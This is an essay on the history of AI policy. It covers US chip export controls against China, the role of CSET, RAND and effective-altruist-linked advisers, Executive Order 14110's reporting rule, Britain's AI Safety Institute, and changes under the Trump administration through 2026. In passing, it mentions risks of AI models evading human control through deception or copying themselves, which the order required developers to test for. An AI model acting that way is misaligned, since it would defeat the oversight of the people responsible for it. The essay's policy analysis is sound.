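*The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) described modern AI as a combination of computing power, algorithms and data. Governments can control computing power more easily than the other two. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) pointed out that companies give away much of their AI software online, so a ban on exporting it would mainly hurt American researchers. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and very few firms can build the machines that make them.

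The most important chipmaking machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Flynn reported that a single firm, ASML in the Netherlands, made only a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year, at $116 million each. *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) estimated that American, Dutch and Japanese companies together held over 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and that China had about 2 per cent.

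Compute also seemed to be growing in importance. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of this between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the "scaling laws" that relate an AI model's performance to the compute used to train it. GPT-3's release in 2020 was further evidence. If the scaling laws held, a country with far fewer chips would struggle to build the best models, however good its engineers were.

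A government can use this leverage by withholding chips to slow a rival down, or by continuing to sell them so that the rival stays dependent and has something to lose. These uses conflict because the more chips the government withholds, the more reason the rival has to make its own.

### What the advisers had recommended

The Commerce Department raised the question of export controls on emerging technologies before CSET did, when it asked for comments in November 2018. CSET's *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) was one of the replies. By August 2019, the Oxford researchers Leung, Fischer and Dafoe had discussed the subject in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), an article in a national security magazine.

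Flynn's paper, which CSET published in February 2020, recommended strict controls on chipmaking equipment. He thought broad controls on AI chips would backfire unless the equipment controls came first, because China would make its own chips. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors, the Chinese builders used a local design, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

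Two months later, Saif Khan and Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse to sell China lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below. They estimated that such controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if advanced chips were given more weight. They still wanted democracies to sell China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, and to refuse only the army and the surveillance agencies. They hoped these sales would shrink the market open to Chinese factories.

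Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, brought the equipment proposal to Congress in September 2020. His testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny, 2020), contains one sentence on the proposal, with a footnote citing Khan and Flynn. Most of the testimony is about immigration, research funding and jobs.

He was also a member of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed denying China advanced lithography machines to stay two generations ahead in chips. The commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage the American industry. For high-end AI chips, it wanted only to prevent their use in mass surveillance and to have companies report sales to China.

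Sullivan then dropped the goal of a fixed lead. In a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The export control rule followed three weeks later.

| Source | Chipmaking equipment | AI chips |
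|---|---|---|
| Flynn, February 2020 | Strict controls | No broad controls until equipment controls exist |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse lithography machines for 45 nm and below | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use |
| Matheny, September 2020 | Controls agreed with allies | No proposal |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Refuse lithography machines for 16 nm and below | Bar use in mass surveillance; report sales to China |
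| October 2022 rule | Restrict American tools for about 16 nm and below | Presume refusal for high-end chips, whoever the buyer |

The government's equipment controls roughly matched what these papers recommended, though Khan and Flynn had wanted to include much older machines. Its chip controls went against their recommendation that commercial chip sales continue even after equipment controls began. Flynn had also warned against controlling chips before equipment, which the government partly addressed by controlling both at once. Khan was working on the policy in the White House by then and may have changed his mind.

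The five documents also mostly involve the same small group of people, so they aren't independent endorsements of the equipment proposal. Matheny ran CSET when it published Khan and Flynn's work, cited them to Congress, and sat on the commission that made a similar proposal. Khan also co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that acknowledges comments from Matheny and Flynn. Haas's theory of epistemic communities would predict this overlap.

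### Jacobin's argument and the replies

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that public documents show longtermists were key players in the decision. It says commentators were too quick to attribute the decision to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. The article names Schmidt, Matheny, Khan and Flynn, along with Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department. Jacobin's follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), claims that the rule gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

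Jacobin is right about the dates and the overlap of people, but "carefully directed" is too strong, given how far the chip ban departed from what CSET had published. The magazine also thinks the language of the bureau's warning that China used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons could have come from a CSET paper. But the bureau had a source that predated CSET. It noted that in February 2015 it had put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers it believed were involved in nuclear explosive work.

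Effective altruists who debated the first article online mostly objected to its use of labels. One said that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and seemed to see AI as a strategic technology the United States should develop before its rivals. Another participant thought this defence too convenient. He argued that if people influenced by longtermism keep doing harmful things, that counts against longtermism, whatever they call themselves. He has a point about the movement's effects, but his argument doesn't explain why a particular official supported the rule. Another commenter replied that even if most longtermists worry about AI, many people who worry about AI are not longtermists.

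They also disputed Jacobin's claim that the controls had done economic damage by upsetting supply chains, since China had only about a tenth of the chip market and factories elsewhere had spare capacity. The critic who made this point still agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls, and found the rise in tension with China worrying.

### Four other explanations

The rule used methods similar to those of the first Trump administration. CSIS notes that its enforcement provisions closely resemble those that had forced Huawei's chip design subsidiary out of the market for several years. The administration had also restricted exports of some AI software in January 2020, a month before Flynn's paper came out (Bown 2020), and the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Washington was already divided over equipment controls. Layton (2020), in *The Art of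 Balancing Economic and National Security*, sorted the participants into those who wanted no restrictions, those who wanted a balance, and those who wanted to separate the two countries' technology altogether. Continuity with earlier policy explains the rule's legal tools well, but it explains less well why the government moved from punishing named companies to restricting a whole country.

The official reason was China's military modernisation. The bureau cited faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, nuclear and missile design, and surveillance that violates human rights. Officials had also tried a narrower control first, as one would expect if this was the real motive. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to CSIS, the centres bought them through shell companies, and the government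 could no longer hope to separate military from civilian buyers. Flynn had instead concluded from the Intel restrictions that China would replace whatever it could not buy.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now works for Anthropic, has suggested that the official reasons were incomplete. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022. Nuclear modelling, he said, was the easiest use of the chips to understand, but it needed too few of them for export controls to have much effect. The military case was not necessarily a pretext, since Chhabra saw progress in language models as a military concern. He expects China's army to use whatever AI the country's companies build, because those companies can no longer refuse the state.

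A third possibility is that both parties had turned against China. If so, people with no known connection to effective altruism should have supported the controls, and many did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), then under Republican control, told the Commerce Department to give up its "post-Cold War, free trade mentality". Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, argued in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) against selling China advanced chips. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, defended chip controls to the Senate after serving in Trump's State Department and National Security Council. Before the October rule existed, South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* had described a "rising chorus" of Americans who favoured confrontation.

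Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden completed an economic-nationalist turn that Trump had begun. According to The Nation (2025), Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, two of the officials behind Biden's wider Asia policy, had written in 2020 that competition with China could help the United States avert decline. This helps explain why officials were receptive to a proposal to restrict China, but not why the proposal focused on compute, since hostility to China could equally have led to more tariffs.

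Finally, the government may have been adopting choke points as a general strategy, to be used in other fields and against other countries. Sullivan's speech is evidence for this. He said that restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on an adversary, and he named biotechnology and clean energy as vital alongside computing. The October rule also covered tools for making flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. Someone concerned only with an AI takeover would have had little reason to include those tools.

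### The people and their longtermism

All four explanations have good evidence behind them, and none rules out a large role for a few advisers. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the process began in 2021 with a small group who arrived at the White House convinced that compute mattered. He named Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Sullivan heard them out while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied nearly everyone else.

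Chhabra's account fits Buchanan's, but both took part in the decision, and participants tend to overrate their own role. Still, the advisers' papers show that several of them had the idea early, and the timing of the rule is hard to explain without them. It came out in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about language models. The United States would probably have tightened its equipment controls under any advisers, since a commission and many members of Congress wanted that. A ban on selling AI chips to all of China that early looks much less likely without this group.

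Showing that their longtermism mattered would take different evidence, such as arguments about extinction or future generations, or a measure justified only if the far future counts heavily. The public record contains very little of either. Flynn's paper is about security and human rights. The nearest thing to a safety argument is a line in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that expresses the hope that democratic control of chips will lead countries to develop technology "safely and ethically". The bureau's statement of its reasons does not mention AI escaping human control. Buchanan said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies".

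The absence of longtermist arguments from public documents is weak evidence about the advisers' motives, because advisers use arguments their colleagues will accept, and Chhabra has more or less said that they did so here. Internal memos might contain different arguments. Even so, the concern he described was a forecast about language models, not a view about future generations.

Longtermism may have had its effect earlier, through Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET. Without that money, Khan, Flynn and Buchanan might not have had a place to write these papers. A donor's concern for the far future could have helped produce the rule even if no official involved shared it. This claim is more modest than Jacobin's and has better evidence.

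### Have the controls worked?

Whether the advice was good is a separate question. In 2022 CSIS interpreted the rule as an attempt to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre production line and push China below its existing level of technology. The policy has failed by that standard. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than ASML's best, can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026. Huawei will package them into AI processors. Oxman (2026) told Congress that Huawei is also trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

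Khan and Flynn had called China's prospects of building a full equipment industry "bleak", and they expected equipment controls to end its hopes of competing in advanced chips. Their forecast assumed that the allies would refuse to sell machines capable of making chips at 45 nanometres or below. The forecast hasn't had a proper test, because the allies never fully did this, and AEI is still urging governments to stop China from buying and upgrading older machines. It is still fair to criticise the advice, because a plan that needed three governments to close nearly every gap was always going to be fragile.

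The controls had large gaps, partly because many of them applied to named organisations. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that foreign toolmakers were selling billions of dollars of equipment a year to restricted Chinese entities that American firms could not supply. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, gave the example of a listed factory with an unlisted one across the street. He also said that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling, which CSIS had already noticed in 2022. Buchanan said that a more aggressive government could have used the foreign direct product rule to block equipment from the start, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese.

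CNAS (2023) warned that barred buyers could also smuggle chips or legally rent computing power through the cloud. Buchanan called the bureau that enforces the rules "chronically underfunded", though he thought the government could fix that.

Allied cooperation has been partial. Harrell (2024) told a congressional commission that Washington had broadly succeeded in persuading the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, and that starting with narrow controls and expanding them was a strength. Officials can find the gaps in early rules and then close them with less accidental damage, but buyers can stock up between rounds. Allen and Goldston found important gaps between American and allied export control laws, so some allies might be unable to match the American rules quickly even if they wanted to.

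China has also retaliated. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025.

Critics also say that the controls led China to do without American technology. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that they push Chinese firms to develop their own tools and buy from third countries, which eventually weakens the American industry. Wessner, in testimony to Congress, cited a March 2026 CSIS study that found the controls had spurred China's localisation drive.

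Defenders of the controls reply that China's drive was already under way. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces it to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and notes that the equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chhabra thinks Beijing gave up on relying on the United States when the Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei. Both sides can be right. China wanted its own industry long before 2022, but Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help build it by buying local tools until the controls restricted their access to better foreign ones.

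Chhabra defends the goal of the largest possible lead by comparing it with that of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. He says CoCom never aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. In his account, that idea became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no comparable rival, so Sullivan was returning to an older practice. His point about the goal is reasonable, but the means were quite different. CoCom's members agreed on a common list, whereas the bureau described its chip control as unilateral. The Soviet Union was also a minor customer for Western electronics, while China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment.

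Chhabra's best argument is that the race would be much tighter if China, which has talented engineers, capital and plenty of electricity, had also been able to buy all the chips it wanted. He is right to compare the present with what would have happened without the controls. A count of Huawei's chips is not enough to judge this, since China might have had those chips and millions of Nvidia's as well. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and Chhabra works for a company that competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for the controls.

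People worried about dangerous AI have more to consider than slowing China, and longtermists disagree about whether racing China makes the world safer. CNAS warned in 2023 that broad restrictions could erode American firms' dominance of the chip market and weaken a means of governing AI everywhere. A government whose firms sell most of the world's AI chips can attach conditions to the sales, such as limits on who may train the most dangerous systems, but it loses that power over any country that can buy from Huawei instead.

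## The 2023 US executive order and Britain's AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which mentioned the danger of AI evading human control. Later that week, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and launched an institute to test powerful models. Press reports linked both policies to effective altruists. The link is easier to check in the American case because one of the outside advisers had told the Senate what he wanted six weeks before Biden signed the order.

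### The reporting rule

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind companies only where an existing law allows. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such risks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

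Nobody can be sure what a model will do before training it, so the order added a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and how it did in safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report the cluster too. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

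The rule did not require companies to get a licence, and the government could not use it to stop a model's release. It also applied to few companies at first. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, described the threshold of 10^26 operations as several times more than any AI system had used.

Alstott himself had proposed that figure in his testimony of 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), as the point at which developers should have to protect their models from theft and submit to independent assessment. The figure may not have been his idea, since he had worked on technology policy at the White House before joining RAND and could have been repeating a number already under discussion there.

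### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Senator Cruz thought Alstott's testimony showed where the order came from. He wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" Alstott had made (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Required the reports; told the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers only; set no security standard for clusters |
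| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Required developers to report their protections, whatever those were |
| Have independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, with unsafe ones held back | Required developers to report the results of their own tests; gave nobody power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour; the closest provision covers clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare |
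| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, identify their customers | Set up a framework to encourage customer screening; made recipients of federal life-science funding buy from suppliers that follow it |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same framework; set no length |

The order contains recognisable but weaker versions of five of the six recommendations. Alstott mostly wanted the government to require precautions, whereas the White House mostly asked companies what precautions they were taking. The biggest difference is over independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, under which the agency can block a launch.

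The order's threshold for clusters was also higher than Alstott's example of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold.

Cruz was therefore wrong about the content, but his suspicion about the source was reasonable. The shared 10^26 figure, the reports on clusters and the two proposals on DNA are too specific to be a likely coincidence. Alstott may have influenced the White House, or both may have drawn on the same earlier discussions. There is evidence of earlier discussions on at least one point, model security. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that companies had promised the White House months earlier,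 in voluntary commitments, to secure their models.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rule and the DNA provisions. Cruz's letter summarises this account. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it made initial recommendations for some provisions.

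These accounts may not conflict, since RAND could have written its initial recommendations as draft text. The disagreement is about how much of that text survived, which nobody can judge without seeing the drafts. Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order.

Politico called Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists, according to VentureBeat, and noted that they had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022. So the officials who received RAND's drafts were dealing with recent colleagues. Ben Buchanan had likewise been a recent colleague of Matheny's when Matheny brought him into the White House.

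Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 according to Politico, or $16 million according to Cruz. About two-thirds of the money arrived in October, the month Biden signed the order, which was too late to have paid for much of the drafting. A gift in April could have paid for more. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records that the October gift of $10.5 million was to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology.

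Open Philanthropy left the choice to Matheny, which gave it less control over individual projects than a grant for a particular study would have. It was also backing one person's judgement. Its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), which describes a further $2.5 million, says that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed the foundation.

Politico reported that some RAND employees worried that the ties to effective altruism could damage RAND's reputation for objectivity. Matheny told staff that it would be irresponsible for RAND to ignore possible catastrophes from AI, especially when policymakers were asking about them. That is a good reason to study the subject, but the employees were also asking whether RAND could do so impartially with this donor's money.

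Nevo objected to the "conspiratorial tone" of Politico's article. He said that RAND has supplied research to policymakers for decades, and that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field has probably dealt with them. He said his centre had not known about the order or been directly involved in it, though its work may have indirectly influenced parts unrelated to security.

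His point about experience explains why a search for experts in 2023 would have found many people with these ties, but not why the White House would take draft text from them, if it did, without getting competing drafts from people with other priorities. It is not publicly known whether the White House sought any.

Cruz weakened a fair request for information with several poor arguments. In his letter, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund it. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Matheny had already left. Cruz mainly argued that the administration wanted to control what Americans could see and say. But the reporting rule does not concern the opinions in a model's output, and the order's provisions on synthetic content mainly concern ways to detect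 and label it.

His argument that the order protected established AI companies is more plausible, but the reporting rule is a bad example because it burdened only the few companies able to train the largest models. Alstott's proposal for independent assessments was closer to the licensing system that critics feared, but the White House did not adopt it.

### The dispute over NIST and RAND

The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including guidance on testing dangerous models. Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. NIST was badly short of resources. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) describes understaffing in key technical areas and buildings below acceptable standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for the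 new institute.

NIST looked for outside help, and Politico reported that it planned a partnership with RAND. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee objected in a letter to NIST that it seemed ready to fund AI safety research without a public notice or an open competition. They also complained that researchers in the field often cite one another and publish without criticism from outside experts. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not decided on any awards.

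The lawmakers' complaint is stronger than Cruz's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. RAND has worked on technology and security for decades and might well have won an open competition. But a competition would have given other applicants a chance to show they could do the job, and NIST would have had to explain its choice.

In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, after press reports that some NIST employees opposed him because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano had strong technical qualifications for the post, having helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback.

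### What else the order covered

Critics of effective altruism often say that fear of catastrophe crowds out attention to the harm AI already does. If that had happened with the order, its provisions on discrimination, privacy and jobs should be thin. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divided the order into 150 requirements. The table uses the institute's line-by-line tracker for everything except civil rights and privacy, where the figures come from counting the order's clauses in the same way.

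| Subject | Requirements | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting on powerful models | 8 | 5 per cent |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 6 | 4 per cent |
| Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity | 9 | 6 per cent |
| Civil rights | 14 | 9 per cent |
| Privacy | 8 | 5 per cent |
| Competition | 8 | 5 per cent |
| Workers | 6 | 4 per cent |

The first three rows contain 23 requirements, many of which deal with ordinary security problems, such as protecting banks from hackers. Civil rights, privacy, competition and workers together account for 36. The order required the Justice Department to report on AI in sentencing, parole and police surveillance, and the Labor Department to publish guidance on discrimination by hiring software. Agencies had to review the personal information they buy from data brokers, a provision Kara Williams highlighted in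 *Summary* (2023) for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The order also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers to keep the AI market competitive.

Concern about catastrophic risk clearly did not keep these subjects out of the order. But a count of provisions is a poor guide to what the White House cared about most. The largest category in Stanford's analysis is hiring technical staff for the government, with 21 requirements, yet few would say that improving federal recruitment was Biden's main reason for issuing the order. The total also depends on how one divides the text. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, say only that the order directs agencies to take more than 100 specific actions.

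Counting provisions also doesn't distinguish strong ones from weak ones. The commentary *On the Executive Order* summed the order up as a demand for reports, almost all from within the government. The reporting rule for powerful models was an exception, because it placed a duty on private companies. By contrast, the order asked agencies to "consider" encouraging employers to follow its principles on workers' wellbeing. A critic could reasonably say that the reporting rule mattered more than a dozen such requests.

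The deadlines are better evidence for the critics. Ninety per cent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed date, compared with 64 per cent of those on civil rights and half of those on workers and on privacy. None of the eight on competition had one. Stanford HAI had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies verifiably carried out a much higher share of the requirements with deadlines than of those without. Part of the difference reflects the type of task, since an agency can finish a report by a set date but has to enforce competition law indefinitely. Even so, the safety section had more of the provisions that agencies were likely to complete on time.

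Enforcement is harder to compare. Civil rights and labour laws already applied to companies using AI, so officials could act on many present harms without an executive order, but no equivalent law covered the training of powerful models. The order may therefore cover some subjects briefly because the government already had powers over them.

Even the requirements with deadlines were hard to check. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the White House said it had completed 21 requirements due within 90 days, but outside researchers could confirm only 11. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69. The White House listed the reporting rule as complete in January 2024, but Stanford HAI rated it "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though an order he issued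 in 2026 contains similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Britain's taskforce and summit

The British government first presented its AI taskforce as a way to strengthen domestic industry. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had obtained Covid vaccines, to help Britain build and adopt safe AI.

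The emphasis soon changed. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In April Hogarth had published a Financial Times essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

By September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and given it an advisory board. Its members included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had become worried that people could lose control of it. But the board also included a deputy national security adviser, a leading doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's first research partners included the Center for AI Safety, which has received Open Philanthropy money.

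Matsakis noted at the time that Politico was tracking how organisations linked to effective altruism were gaining influence in both Britain and the United States. Britain already had such ties, since Toby Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office. None of this shows that Sunak or Hogarth accepted longtermist ethics, and Hogarth's essay warned about a technology he expected to arrive soon.

Hogarth also had a financial interest, because he had invested in Anthropic. The government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building such models. This was stricter than Moskovitz's later decision to move his shares to a nonprofit, and Hogarth needed the stricter remedy more because he was taking a public post.

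The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but the summit's programme concentrated on the most advanced models. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, wrote to Sunak to say that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

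Sunak was more cautious than his critics sometimes suggested. In a speech a week before the summit, he repeated experts' warnings about extinction but said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now. The American delegation wanted a broader agenda. Vice President Kamala Harris's definition of AI risks, which Cruz's letter quotes, covered threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity.

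The charge of crowding out other concerns fits the British summit better than the American order. Sunak had chosen frontier AI as the summit's subject, and it had limited places and lasted two days, so time spent on loss of control could not go to discrimination at work. Biden's order had no such limit, because he could add another section.

### From safety to security

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. It tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and studied the models' effects on society and the risk of losing control of them. Jade Leung, one of the Oxford researchers who had written about AI export controls in 2019, became its chief technology officer.

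Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and making child abuse images.

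The institute's work suggests that it kept to the ideas behind the Bletchley summit, although some people took its new name as a retreat from them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It also continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. Ministers had kept this concern, the one that most worries the AI safety community, when they cut the one closest to AI ethics.

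The idea therefore survived a change of governing party, which counts against the view that it depended on a few advisers who had won over Sunak. Two governments with different political aims wanted a public body that could test powerful models, and the national security case for one would make sense to officials who had never heard of longtermism.

The technical advisers changed less than the ministers did. Leung stayed on and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, so Labour still had advice from some of the people who had built the institute under the Conservatives. A stronger test would be whether the work on loss of control continues after they leave.

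## What changed under advisers who reject the worldview

President Biden's advisers left the White House in January 2025, and people who thought the danger of an AI catastrophe was exaggerated replaced them. If advisers with ties to longtermism had been decisive, American policy should have moved away from their aims. It mostly did for about a year, but in 2026 the government resumed testing powerful models before release and briefly restricted one model more severely than Biden had restricted any.

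### The case for speed

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the technology podcast *All-In*, was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) sums up the premise of the agenda Sacks helped build: move fast, remove regulation, and treat China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the overriding threat. This outlook is commonly called accelerationism.

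Accelerationists think rules meant to prevent an unlikely disaster do certain harm for very little benefit. They also distrust companies that ask for such rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent wants safety regulation, officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would gain from it. Sacks later accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups.

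Their other argument is about China. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks sees the AI race with China as potentially existential and believes that regulation would make the United States fall behind. He agrees with many AI safety researchers about how much is at stake, but he fears a Chinese lead more than losing control of AI.

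### What changed, and what stayed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. In July 2025 he released an AI Action Plan at a ceremony that Fortune (2025) called a victory lap for the accelerationists. His administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected the idea twice, so the administration turned to executive action, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

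Biden's officials issued the AI diffusion rule, one of several rules on chips, in January 2025. It sorted the world's countries into tiers, letting close allies buy AI chips freely and limiting sales to most others. It also controlled exports of the most advanced AI models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The October 2022 controls on China stayed in force, including those on chipmaking equipment, but Trump made exceptions for particular chips. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall within Biden's limits. The Commerce Department still blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume that summer after Nvidia's Jensen Huang personally lobbied the president, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much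 stronger chip that the controls had kept out of China.

| Policy | What Trump's officials did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked it in January 2025 | A June 2026 order sets up voluntary vetting of models |
| AI diffusion rule | Withdrew it in May 2025 | Not revived |
| October 2022 controls on China | Kept them | In force, with exceptions |
| H20 chip | Blocked sales, then allowed them | Beijing told firms not to buy it |
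| H200 chip | Agreed to sales in December 2025 | Open to approved Chinese customers |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed it | Tests some models before release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreigners from using it in June 2026 | Ban proved temporary |

The end of the reporting rule fits the view that Biden's advisers were decisive. The chip sales fit it less well. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which is close to Khan and Flynn's case for continuing commercial sales. On that point, his policy was closer to CSET's published advice than Biden's ban had been.

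The loudest protests against the H20 sales came from security hawks. Experts and former officials from the first Trump administration wrote to Lutnick that the decision endangered America's military and economic edge in AI. Phenomenal World describes a split between these hawks and a business camp led by Sacks, which regards export controls as lost earnings. Lutnick's remark also angered officials in Beijing, who steered Chinese developers away from the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, which undermined the strategy of selling China chips to keep it dependent.

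### The return of model testing

The institute that Biden's Commerce Department created to test AI models survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. Nusca (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* that officials now justified testing more by immediate national security threats than by existential danger or AI ethics.

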